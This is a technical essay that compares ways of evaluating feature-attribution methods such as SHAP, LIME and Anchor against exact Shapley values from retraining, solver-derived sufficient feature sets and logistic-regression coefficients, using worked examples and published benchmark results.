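The Toulouse group chose to retrain the classifier. In *Explaining single predictions*, Ferrettini, Aligon and Soulé-Dupuy (2020) first tried two simpler measures on the iris dataset, which gives petal and sepal lengths and widths for flowers of three species. The "loss" of a feature is how far the classifier's confidence falls when they retrain it without that feature. The "gain" is how far confidence rises above its level with no features when they train the classifier on that feature alone.

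Ferrettini and colleagues explained a decision tree that used only the petal measurements. For the species *setosa*, the loss was zero for all four features, because either petal measurement can identify the species without the other. The gain was 0.316 for each petal measurement, 0.211 for sepal length and 0.104 for sepal width. They preferred the gain because they thought it closer to what the tree does during training. The gain does show which measurements carry information about the species, but it also gives credit to the sepal measurements, which this tree never used.

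The gain measures one feature at a time, so the paper then uses Shapley values, which cover every combination of features. With four features, the gain is the term in the Shapley sum where $S$ is empty, and it has a weight of 1/4, so the problem with the sepals still partly affects the Shapley values.

In *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation*, Ferrettini and four co-authors use the full computation, which they call the "complete" method, as the reference. They chose 243 classification datasets from OpenML, each with at most nine attributes (features), and trained a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM) on each, for a total of 486 runs. A dataset with nine attributes has 511 non-empty subsets, and each subset needs its own trained model.

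They compared three families of methods with this reference. Depth-$k$ methods use the Shapley formula but drop every $S$ with $k$ or more attributes, and multiply the remaining weights by $n/k$ to compensate. Depth 1 considers each attribute alone, and depth $n$ is the complete method. The second family is SHAP, tested as KernelSHAP and as TreeSHAP, a version for tree models. The third is their own "coalitional" methods, which sort the attributes into groups and consider only combinations within a group. If the groups are {A}, {B, C} and {D}, the influence of B depends on B alone and on B with C, but never on B with A.

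The paper justifies the depth-$k$ shortcut on the grounds that larger subsets have a "lesser impact on the Shapley value". The Shapley weights don't support this, because each subset size gets the same total weight. Larger subsets matter less only if an attribute adds little once many others are known, which can happen when attributes overlap.

The distance in the group's April 2021 preprint is

$$d(e, r) = \frac{\sum_i \sqrt{(e_i - r_i)^2}}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

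where $e$ is the list of influences from the method under test and $r$ is the list from the complete method. The preprint calls this a normalised Euclidean distance, but the square root is inside the sum, so the formula adds up absolute differences. The normalisation suggests a misprint. If influences lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible Euclidean distance is $2\sqrt{n}$, and dividing by that gives a score between 0 and 1. The printed formula can reach 3 with nine attributes. This matters if the group's code follows the printed version. When every attribute is wrong by the same amount, the Euclidean score doesn't depend on the number of attributes, but the printed score grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so a method could seem to get worse on wider datasets just because of the formula.

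Depth 1 was farthest from the reference, and the error fell as $k$ rose. TreeSHAP's error on random forests was between those of depth 4 and depth 5. This average is hard to interpret on its own because 93 of the 243 datasets have four attributes or fewer, which makes depth 4 identical to the reference. But the group also reports the same result for the 30 datasets with at least six attributes and 500 instances, where neither depth 4 nor depth 5 is exact.

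On SVMs, KernelSHAP took on average about 40 times as long as the complete method, although it is designed to avoid the full computation. The complete method trains its models once and reuses them for every instance, while KernelSHAP perturbs each instance many times. The preprint is inconsistent about TreeSHAP's running time. In one passage it falls between those of depth 1 and depth 2, but in two others TreeSHAP is slower on average than the complete method.

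Of the coalitional methods, grouping by principal components (combinations of attributes that vary together) was the fastest and least accurate, while a "reverse" method that grouped attributes with little linear overlap was the slowest and most accurate. These methods could also cap the number of combinations at a share of the complete method's. On random forests with a cap of 50%, the principal-component version took about as long as depth 3, but its error was closer to that of depth 5. On SVMs with small datasets, some coalitional methods took longer than the complete method because searching for the right group size took more time than the grouping saved.

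The group also tried one of its methods, which groups attributes by Spearman correlation, on the records of 409 hospital patients with Covid-19. A random forest predicted with 74% accuracy whether each patient's condition would get worse. The Spearman method explained the whole dataset in 51 seconds, while KernelSHAP took more than 18 minutes. KernelSHAP gave almost no influence to cardiovascular disease or cancer, and the group counts this against it because the medical literature lists them as risk factors. Here the group is judging how plausible the explanation is. A forest that is wrong about a quarter of the patients may well not use some real risk factors, and a faithful explanation would then give them no influence.

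### The comparison on 304 datasets

Doumard, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences*, extended the comparison to 304 OpenML datasets with up to 13 features. They added LIME and two more models, logistic regression and gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They again used the complete method as the reference, but measured distance as the mean absolute difference per feature.

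For all four models, KernelSHAP was closest to the reference on datasets with fewer than six features, followed by the Spearman method. On datasets with more features, the Spearman method was closest, and TreeSHAP, which works only on the two tree-based models, was closer than KernelSHAP. LIME was farthest from the reference, though it used only 100 perturbed samples per instance. KernelSHAP was also limited, because it represented the whole dataset by ten cluster centres to save time.

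Distances generally fell as the number of features rose. Doumard and colleagues think this is probably because each feature then has less influence on the prediction. If so, the distance for an all-zero explanation would also have fallen, so the fall doesn't show that the methods get better with more features.

Doumard and colleagues looked more closely at a dataset of 462 South African men, using a random forest to predict heart disease. Two of the features, obesity (body mass index) and adiposity (estimated body fat), have a correlation of 0.72. In the LIME and SHAP explanations, greater obesity lowered the predicted risk. In the explanations from the complete and Spearman methods, the influences of obesity and adiposity tended to rise and fall together. They conclude that LIME and SHAP can't handle features that depend on one another.

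I would read this result differently if the forest itself predicts a lower risk for obese men once their body fat is taken into account, which is possible with two such similar features. A negative influence would then be faithful. The complete method can't show whether this happens, because it combines results from many different forests. Half of its subsets contain just one of the two features, and a forest trained on such a subset has to use that feature as a stand-in for both.

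A longer version, *A quantitative approach for the comparison of additive local explanation methods* (2023), uses the same 304 datasets with six metrics. It adds that changing the settings of LIME and SHAP may make them behave in unwanted ways, and concludes that the methods are complementary.

### A feature and its copy

A minimal example shows what these distances combine. Let $x_1$ be either 1 or −1 with equal chance, let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, and let the model be $f = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. We want to explain the model's output at (1, 1), which is 1. When no features are known, the output is the average, 0.

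| Known features | Output under perturbation | Output under retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. Under perturbation, we hold $x_2$ at 1 and draw $x_1$ independently, so the model's average output is 0. Under retraining, a new model learns from $x_2$ alone and predicts perfectly, because $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$.

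With two features, the Shapley formula averages a feature's contribution when it comes first and when it comes second. Under perturbation, $x_1$ contributes 1 in both positions and $x_2$ contributes 0, so the attributions are (1, 0). Under retraining, whichever feature comes first contributes 1 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs are exact Shapley values and add up to 1, but the Euclidean distance between them is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25} \approx 0.71$.

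If (0.5, 0.5) is the reference, this distance is both large and uninformative. The reference is the centre of the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so all four corners are equally far from it. Perturbation correctly gives all the credit to the one feature the model uses, but it scores the same as (0, 1), which gives all the credit to the feature the model ignores, and (0, 0), which gives no credit to either feature.

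Retraining returns (0.5, 0.5) for the model $f = x_2$ as well, because its result doesn't depend on which column the original model uses. It measures how much each feature could help a learner, so it describes the data and the training procedure at least as much as the model. Conditioning keeps the original model but gives the same answer here, because $x_1$ must be 1 whenever $x_2$ is.

But perturbation has a serious weakness too. To find the output with only $x_2$ known, it gives the model inputs such as (−1, 1), which never occur. A second model, $g = 6x_1 - 5x_2$, makes the same predictions as $f$ on every possible input, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Perturbation nevertheless gives $g$ attributions of (6, −5), while retraining and conditioning give (0.5, 0.5) for both models. Anyone who cares only about predictions on real inputs could reasonably call the 6 and the −5 artefacts.

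Which answer is better depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose that $x_2$ is a personal characteristic that a bank must not use, and $x_1$ is a column that matches it exactly. An auditor needs (1, 0) to find out whether the model uses the forbidden column, but learns more from (0.5, 0.5) about whether the decisions depend on information about that characteristic.

In the Toulouse results, the complete, depth-$k$ and coalitional methods all retrain the model, while SHAP perturbs the inputs of one fixed model. Part of SHAP's "error" therefore arises because it estimates a different quantity, and more samples would not remove it. The depth-$k$ and coalitional methods can approach the reference by including more subsets, and they equal it when they include them all. Doumard and colleagues call the complete method "of course the most accurate", which follows from their definition of accuracy.

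Retraining can also make the reference noisy. A random forest depends on random draws during training, so adding an irrelevant feature and retraining may change the output slightly, which gives the feature a small influence it shouldn't have.

### Objections and replies

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cautions, according to DFKI's site, that validating one explanation method by another may pass on shared biases or assumptions, and so gives limited evidence that either is correct. This concern applies to the coalitional methods, which all assume that retraining is the right way to remove a feature. If that assumption is wrong for the user's purpose, their small distances are weak evidence that they are correct.

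Exact Shapley values have better support as a reference than, say, an occlusion map, because the Shapley formula follows from four conditions that many people find reasonable, and exact computation adds no sampling error. However, the conditions apply to whichever value function is chosen, so they support (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) equally. Even the null condition doesn't guarantee zero for a feature that the model ignores, because under retraining $x_2$ does change $v$.

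*The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes how different value functions give different Shapley values. One reply is that choosing a value function amounts to choosing a question, and the Shapley value is unique once the evaluator has chosen. I think this is right, but it means the reference can only rank methods that try to answer the same question.

Adding causal knowledge might also reduce the number of answers. *Asymmetric Shapley values* adds it, in effect, by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, only the order with $x_1$ first remains, and even retraining then gives (1, 0). But if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, retraining gives (0, 1), although the model still reads only $x_1$. The evaluator therefore has to justify both a causal claim and a value function.

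Recent studies also raise concerns about whether Shapley values order features correctly, according to *Social Ranking for Feature Selection* (Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby, 2025). Researchers who explain predictions by logical proof object that a feature irrelevant to every such proof can still have a nonzero Shapley value.

### Scoring estimators against exact values

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. The complete method needs 8,191 trained models for 13 features and more than a billion for 30. Perturbation avoids the retraining but still evaluates the fixed model on every subset, averaging over many substitute values for each. A full computation is therefore possible only for tables with few features, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. In Doumard and colleagues' study, KernelSHAP and the Spearman method had already swapped ranks at around six features.

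Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, reduced the computation by sampling. One can draw feature orders at random, record what each feature contributes in each order, and average its contributions. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), with unknown features set to zero, $x_1$ contributes 1 if it comes second and 0 if it comes first. Its exact Shapley value is therefore 0.5. The estimate from $m$ random orders has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.05 with 100 orders and 0.005 with 10,000.

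Exact values are well suited to checking this kind of approximation, as long as the value function is the same on both sides. Suppose an estimate $e$ is right on average about the perturbation values $\phi^P$, but the evaluator compares it with the retraining values $\phi^R$. Then

$$E\,\lVert e - \phi^R \rVert^2 = \lVert \phi^P - \phi^R \rVert^2 + E\,\lVert e - \phi^P \rVert^2.$$

Only the second term is estimation error, which shrinks with more samples. The first term is the gap between the two questions, and in the copied-feature example it stays at 0.5 however long the estimator runs.

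The first term can account for a method's whole distance, as it does for TreeSHAP. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness*, which uses TreeSHAP as a competing method, describes it as an exact, polynomial-time method. The Toulouse group gives TreeSHAP an error score between those of depth 4 and depth 5. They can both be right, because TreeSHAP is exact for a fixed model, while the Toulouse reference is computed by retraining the model. TreeSHAP doesn't sample feature orders, so its distance from that reference can't come from sampling them.

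Researchers have also found formulas for some other models that give exact values without going through every subset. *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models* compares how two kinds of classifier recognise chemical compounds. For the SVMs it uses the Tanimoto kernel, a measure of chemical similarity, because exact Shapley values were not available for other kernels at the time. It reports that approximate values for these SVMs had correlated too poorly with the exact ones to give an accurate explanation. *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models* extends the exact calculation to the more widely used radial basis function kernel and gives the same warning about SHAP's approximation. This is strong evidence against using the approximation on such models, provided the exact and approximate calculations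 treat absent features alike. Otherwise, some of the mismatch again comes from the value function.

Conditioning is harder to check. *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations* points out that precise values require conditional expectations, which are difficult to estimate. The evaluator needs to know how the features depend on one another, which she also has to estimate for real data. She can avoid this problem by simulating data from a distribution she chooses, but the result may then depend on that choice.

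A small distance from exact values with the same value function shows that an estimator is accurate, but not that the value function suits the user's question or that a list of Shapley values is a good explanation. The Toulouse group could have separated estimation error from the effect of the value function on its own datasets. With nine attributes, computing exact perturbation values only requires evaluating one fixed model on 512 attribute subsets, averaging each over a background sample. KernelSHAP's distance from those values would be its estimation error, and the distance between those values and the complete method's would show how much the choice between perturbing and retraining matters on real data.

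## Logical proofs as the reference

Unlike a Shapley value, a sufficient set does not depend on a value function. It is a set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are, and it contains no feature that we could drop without losing the guarantee. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, a set $X$ gives this guarantee if every possible input $z$ satisfies

$$\bigl(z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in X\bigr) \Rightarrow f(z) = f(x)$$

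and it is a sufficient set if no smaller set inside $X$ does the same. A different sufficient set for the same prediction may still have fewer features.

### Finding a sufficient set

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. The tree predicts 1 if $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. Otherwise it predicts 0. To explain the prediction of 0 at (0, 0, 0, 0), we start with all four features fixed and try to free them one at a time.

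| Feature we try to free | Features still fixed at 0 | Can the prediction change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_2, x_3, x_4$ | No | Drop $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $x_3, x_4$ | Yes, at (0, 1, 0, 0) | Keep $x_2$ |
| $x_3$ | $x_2, x_4$ | Yes, at (0, 0, 1, 0) | Keep $x_3$ |
| $x_4$ | $x_2, x_3$ | Yes, at (0, 0, 0, 1) | Keep $x_4$ |

The sufficient set is $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$. One pass is enough, because freeing more features can't restore a guarantee that has already failed.

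With 16 possible inputs, we can check each step by hand. For larger models, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proposed using a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The evaluator translates the model into a formula and, for each feature, uses the solver to look for an input that matches the other fixed features but gets a different prediction. The feature has to stay in the explanation if the solver finds such an input, and can be removed if the solver proves that none exists. This takes only one solver call per feature, but a single call can take very long.

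The result is provably correct for the model because the formula reproduces the model exactly and the solver's proof covers every input, not a sample. The result shows what guarantees the prediction, even if the prediction is wrong.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), the same three researchers extended the approach to boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. Their running example is a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes and correctly labels a pit viper a reptile. They explained this prediction with Anchor, a successor to LIME that returns a rule instead of weights. Anchor's rule was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset fits the rule, but the model labels it an amphibian. The solver's sufficient set was no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

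The two explanations share two features out of eight, an IoU of 0.25. A more basic fault in Anchor's rule is that half of its features, hair and teeth, can't affect any prediction because the model never tests for them.

### Checking LIME and Anchor

Ignatiev and colleagues then checked explanations for every distinct record in five datasets. Two are about credit (*lending* and *german*), two are about reoffending (*recidivism* and *compas*), and *adult* is about whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The models had 50 trees per class, each three levels deep. An explanation was wrong if the solver found an input that matched it but got a different prediction. It was redundant if it guaranteed the prediction and would still have done so with a feature removed. It was correct if it was neither wrong nor redundant.

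| Dataset | Records | LIME: wrong | LIME: redundant | LIME: correct | Anchor: wrong | Anchor: redundant | Anchor: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
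| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Rule length explains much of the difference between datasets. On *german*, Anchor's rules averaged 2.2 features, while the shortest sufficient sets averaged 6.3, so a typical rule was too short to guarantee the prediction. On *lending*, Anchor's rules averaged 1.3 features and the shortest sufficient sets 1.4, and nearly all of the rules were correct.

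Whether Anchor should have to pass this test is debatable. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that it should, because Anchor's creators describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". But the creators' formal definition requires the prediction to hold only for a large share of the inputs that fit the rule, 95% by default. A rule with a single counterexample among thousands of inputs could meet that definition and still count as wrong in the table.

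Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured this share instead. They trained small neural networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, which makes them easy to translate into logic. With a program that approximately counts a formula's solutions, they estimated how many inputs fit each rule and how many of those get the same prediction. The second number divided by the first is the rule's precision. For 300 inputs from each of three datasets, Anchor reported an average precision of about 0.99. The counts differed from Anchor's figures by an average of 0.13 for *lending*, 0.25 for *recidivism* and 0.34 for *adult*, where rules therefore held on average for only about 65% of the inputs that fit them.

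This is stronger evidence against Anchor than the table, because it uses Anchor's own measure of quality. Some of the gap may come from counting every combination of feature values equally, including unusual ones. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gap fell to 0.20 on *adult* but barely changed on *recidivism*, at 0.21. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports that Anchor's rules were neither precise nor short even when Anchor was also given uniformly sampled data to make the comparison fairer.

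### Turning an attribution into a set

LIME returns weights, so the evaluator has to decide which features count as its explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues set LIME to return as many features as there were in a sufficient set they had already computed. An ordinary user wouldn't know this number, which makes LIME's high error rates more striking. With the number fixed, though, LIME could fail by choosing one wrong feature, and the table doesn't separate explanations with one wrong feature from those with every feature wrong.

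Converting the weights to a set of features discards their size and order, and can discard their signs. In the four-feature tree, with all inputs equally likely, the exact Shapley values at (0, 0, 0, 0) are 0.172 for $x_1$ and −0.120 for each of the others. Keeping the three features with the largest absolute values gives $x_1$ and two of the others, which is not a sufficient set, but keeping the three that pushed the output down towards 0 gives exactly the right set. The same attribution can therefore pass or fail depending on how we convert it, which is separate from how the method computed it.

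Ignatiev and colleagues also offer a way to measure how far a wrong explanation is from a correct one. Their repair procedure starts from the wrong explanation and tries to drop the features outside it first, so the sufficient set it finds tends to keep much of the original. The number of features that change could serve as the distance, although the procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest change.

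### The dispute over Shapley values

In the four-feature tree, $x_1$ has the largest absolute Shapley value, although no sufficient set contains it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that such results make Shapley values misleading. They call a feature relevant if at least one sufficient set contains it. Equivalently, it belongs to some minimal group of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. They expect an importance score to be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones, and show that exact Shapley values can violate both conditions.

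One of their examples is the function $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_3)$, which returns $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. The table gives the average output when we know only some of the features and all values of the others are equally likely.

| Known features | Explaining (1, 0, 1) | Explaining (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
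| $x_3$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 1 |

At (1, 0, 1), the function returns $x_2$, which is 0. The only sufficient set is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. But $x_3$ adds 1/4 when it comes first, with a Shapley weight of 1/3, and 1/4 when it joins $x_2$, with a weight of 1/6. Its other contributions are zero, so its Shapley value is 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. This credit comes from its effect on inputs where $x_1$ is 0, although $x_1$ is 1 here.

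At (1, 1, 1), the sufficient sets are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, so all three features are relevant. But the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0, because it adds 1/4 when it joins $x_2$ and subtracts 1/4 when it joins $x_3$, with equal weights, and its other contributions are zero. $x_3$ also appears in one of the two sets, but its Shapley value is 1/8.

Marques-Silva and Huang looked for such cases in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero Shapley value for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked first, though this happened in only 0.16% of individual predictions. Most of these functions are unlike anything a model would learn from data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that similar examples exist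 for any larger number of features, but not that they are common in trained models.

Huang and Marques-Silva also tested the SHAP tool, but compared it with exact Shapley values instead of sufficient sets. On decision trees trained on six small datasets, SHAP's ranking of the features matched the exact ranking for only 113 of 3,200 inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang say the result shows little to no correlation, which seems too strong. Nearly all the inputs had nine or ten features, and about 95% of the rankings had at most 12 pairs of features in the wrong order. A random ranking of nine features would get 18 pairs wrong on average, if there are no ties.

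Shapley values measure how the average output shifts as features become known, and learning $x_3$ does shift it, which explains the 1/8. A defender can reply that they were never meant to identify guarantees, but that doesn't make the 1/8 a good account of the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example that is especially hard to defend. A model with two binary features outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1. If $x_1$ is 0, it outputs 3/2 when $x_2$ is 1 and −1/2 when $x_2$ is 0. At (1, 1), changing $x_2$ has no effect as long as $x_1$ stays at 1, but $x_2$ gets a Shapley value of 1/4 and $x_1$ gets 0.

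The critics later proposed a remedy. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position and adopts a value function inspired by voting games, where a group of voters either wins or loses. In the simplest version, a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The Shapley values at (1, 0, 1) then become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and those at (1, 1, 1) become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An irrelevant feature always gets zero because adding it to a set never creates a guarantee, while every relevant feature creates one for at least one set and so gets a positive score.

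These scores agree with sufficient sets by construction, so their agreement isn't evidence that sufficient sets are the right reference. The scores are also unsigned and add up to 1, so a loan applicant can't use them to find out how many points she lost because of each feature. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) also scores features from their sufficient sets, but uses other indices of voting power. It rules out the Shapley value because its calculation also uses sets that are not minimal.

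Corrected scores can take a lot of computation. For one class of Boolean circuits, ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is hard. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore doubted in 2023 that any corrected score respecting relevance could be computed quickly for that class. In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues identify types of classifier for which some corrected scores are feasible to compute. They also propose a change to the SHAP tool that removes some of the problems with little effect on its speed.

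### Several proofs for one prediction

If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is 1, an input with both features has two sufficient sets. The pit viper's classification also has two, because under the toy model's published scores, no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins and no legs guarantee "reptile" when combined with either the tail or the venom. The tail keeps the amphibian score low enough that the animal counts as a reptile even without venom, and the venom makes the reptile score high enough to win even without the tail. The solver returns one of these sets, depending on the order in which it tries to drop features.

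The two sets have an IoU of 0.71, so an evaluator who used one as the reference would mark down an explanation that matched the other perfectly. She could compare each explanation with the nearest sufficient set, but Huang and Marques-Silva note that the number of sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. She could more easily use the solver to check whether the explanation itself guarantees the prediction, as Ignatiev and colleagues did.

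### Impossible inputs

The guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including unrealistic ones such as an animal that has feathers and gives milk. A sufficient set may need extra features just to rule out such cases. Narodytska and colleagues allow the evaluator to add a formula that describes the valid inputs, but note that such a formula may not exist for images.

Restricting the inputs can also change which features are sufficient. In the earlier example of a feature and its copy, only $\{x_1\}$ is sufficient over all combinations of feature values, but $\{x_2\}$ is also sufficient over the inputs that can occur, even though the model never reads it. The evaluator has to choose which set of inputs to use, just as they have to choose between perturbation and conditioning for Shapley values.

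### Larger models

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues considered their method suitable for small and medium-sized models. Checking an explanation took 1.33 seconds on average for *german* and less than 0.2 seconds for the other datasets, but finding a sufficient set with the fewest features took 63 seconds for *german*. Neural networks are harder to handle. Those in the model-counting study had about 25 neurons per layer, but their formulas still contained 80,000 to 290,000 clauses.

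Accepting less than a full guarantee can reduce the work. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* looks for sets of features that fix the prediction with high probability, and for most of the inputs tested these sets averaged between five and nine features. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues also covers explanations computed from a sample of the model's behaviour. These don't require the evaluator to translate a network into logic, so the network's size matters much less, but the proof covers only the sampled inputs.

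## Transparent models as the reference

Logical proofs need a solver because nobody can see from an opaque model's parameters what guarantees a prediction. With a transparent model, such as a linear formula, the evaluator can read the explanation directly from the model. She applies each explanation method as if the model were opaque, then measures the distance between the method's output and the explanation she read.

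Because the reference explanation comes from the model itself, a researcher can train the model on real data without assuming that it learned any particular pattern. However, this works only for models simple enough not to need an explanation method. Researchers disagree even about what to take from a linear formula as the reference explanation.

### OpenXAI

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source benchmark with public leaderboards. It includes seven real tabular datasets on credit, income, reoffending and health, with between 768 and 102,209 records each. For each dataset, Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. A logistic regression converts a linear score into a probability, and the coefficients of that score serve as the reference explanation for every input. The neural networks have no such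 coefficients, so Agarwal and colleagues evaluated explanations of them in other ways, such as perturbation tests.

They compared six explanation methods and a random explanation on the first 1,000 test inputs of each dataset. Besides the familiar methods, they included gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The table shows two of the scores for logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, and on Adult Income.

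| Method | HELOC: feature agreement | HELOC: Spearman | Adult: feature agreement | Adult: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.876 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.291 | 0.359 | 0.215 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.291 | 0.363 | 0.319 |
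| Random | 0.149 | 0.002 | 0.188 | 0.003 |

On HELOC, SHAP was only slightly better than chance at finding the most important features. It was worse than chance on rank agreement, which also requires those features to be in the right positions (0.029 against 0.046 for chance).

Agarwal and colleagues say they average the agreement scores over every possible length of the top-feature list. A random explanation would then score about 0.5, but its actual scores are close to what chance would give if the lists stopped at about a quarter of the features (six out of 23 for HELOC and four out of 13 for Adult). The agreement scores therefore probably cover only the top of each ranking.

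The plain gradient could hardly fail this test, because for a logistic regression it equals the coefficients multiplied by a number that is the same for every feature, so it always ranks the features in the reference order. The perfect score for integrated gradients is more surprising, because the usual formula multiplies the average gradient by each feature's difference from its baseline value. With a baseline of zero, that formula would rank the features exactly as gradient × input does and would also score 0.205 on HELOC, so the version in the benchmark must have left out the multiplication.

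The four methods that did well all return slopes, which estimate how fast the output changes with each feature. Gradient × input, which multiplies the slope by the feature's value, and SHAP, which multiplies it by the feature's distance from its average, both did badly. The ranking therefore reflects what kind of number each method returns, and is weak evidence of how well the method explains the model.

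A perturbation test in the same benchmark agrees with this ranking, but also favours slopes. It adds a little random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the predicted probability changes. As in Picard and colleagues' noise test, only the coefficients of a linear score matter. On HELOC, the change was 0.076 for the plain gradient, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for the random explanation.

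*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that lists OpenXAI among the most popular toolkits for evaluating attributions. However, its own comparison of toolkits lists OpenXAI as having no ground truth, which leaves out the logistic regression coefficients that OpenXAI uses for this purpose.

### Coefficients and contributions

In the linear model $f = 2x_1 + 5x_2$, the coefficients, 2 and 5, rank $x_2$ first. At the point (3, 0.1), the contributions $w_i x_i$ are 6 and 0.5, which rank $x_1$ first. If both features have a mean of zero, SHAP returns exactly these contributions, while the plain gradient returns the coefficients. SHAP therefore gets the order wrong if the coefficients are the reference, and the gradient gets it wrong if the contributions are.

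In the loan example, a coefficient shows the effect of one more unit, while the contributions divide up the output of 6.5. An applicant who wants to know what to change may learn more from the coefficients, provided the units are comparable, but she needs the contributions to see where her score came from. The coefficients are the same for every applicant, so they describe the model as a whole, whereas LIME and SHAP are supposed to explain one prediction at a time.

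Koenen and Wright, whose simulations showed plain gradients failing to track a feature's contribution, argue that gradients are unsuitable as a reference for methods that decompose an output. This objection applies to OpenXAI's scores for SHAP and gradient × input, which do try to decompose the output. Coefficients remain a reasonable reference for methods that estimate slopes. (A large coefficient still doesn't show that a feature is related to the outcome, since the feature may be a suppressor variable, which only helps to cancel noise in another feature.)

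An evaluator who prefers contributions still has to choose between the raw contribution $w_i x_i$ and the centred contribution $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, as with the loan applicant. If the mean of $x_1$ were 2.95 instead of zero, the centred contributions in the example would be 0.1 and 0.5, and $x_2$ would rank first again.

For a classifier, she also has to choose the output scale. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, but not in the probability $p$. Suppose that the 6.5 in the example is a log-odds score and that zero replaces any unknown feature. The exact Shapley values are then 6 and 0.5 for the log odds, a ratio of 12 to 1. For the probability, they are 0.437 and 0.062, a ratio of 7 to 1, because $x_1$ alone lifts the probability from 0.5 to almost 1.

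Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, is also additive in the log odds. Each feature contributes

$$\log \frac{\mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_{c,i}, \sigma_{c,i})}{\mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_{\neg c,i}, \sigma_{\neg c,i})},$$

where the numerator is the density of the feature's value in the predicted class and the denominator is its density in the other class. The evaluator can therefore derive additive scores from linear regression, logistic regression and naive Bayes without any outside assumption about which features matter.

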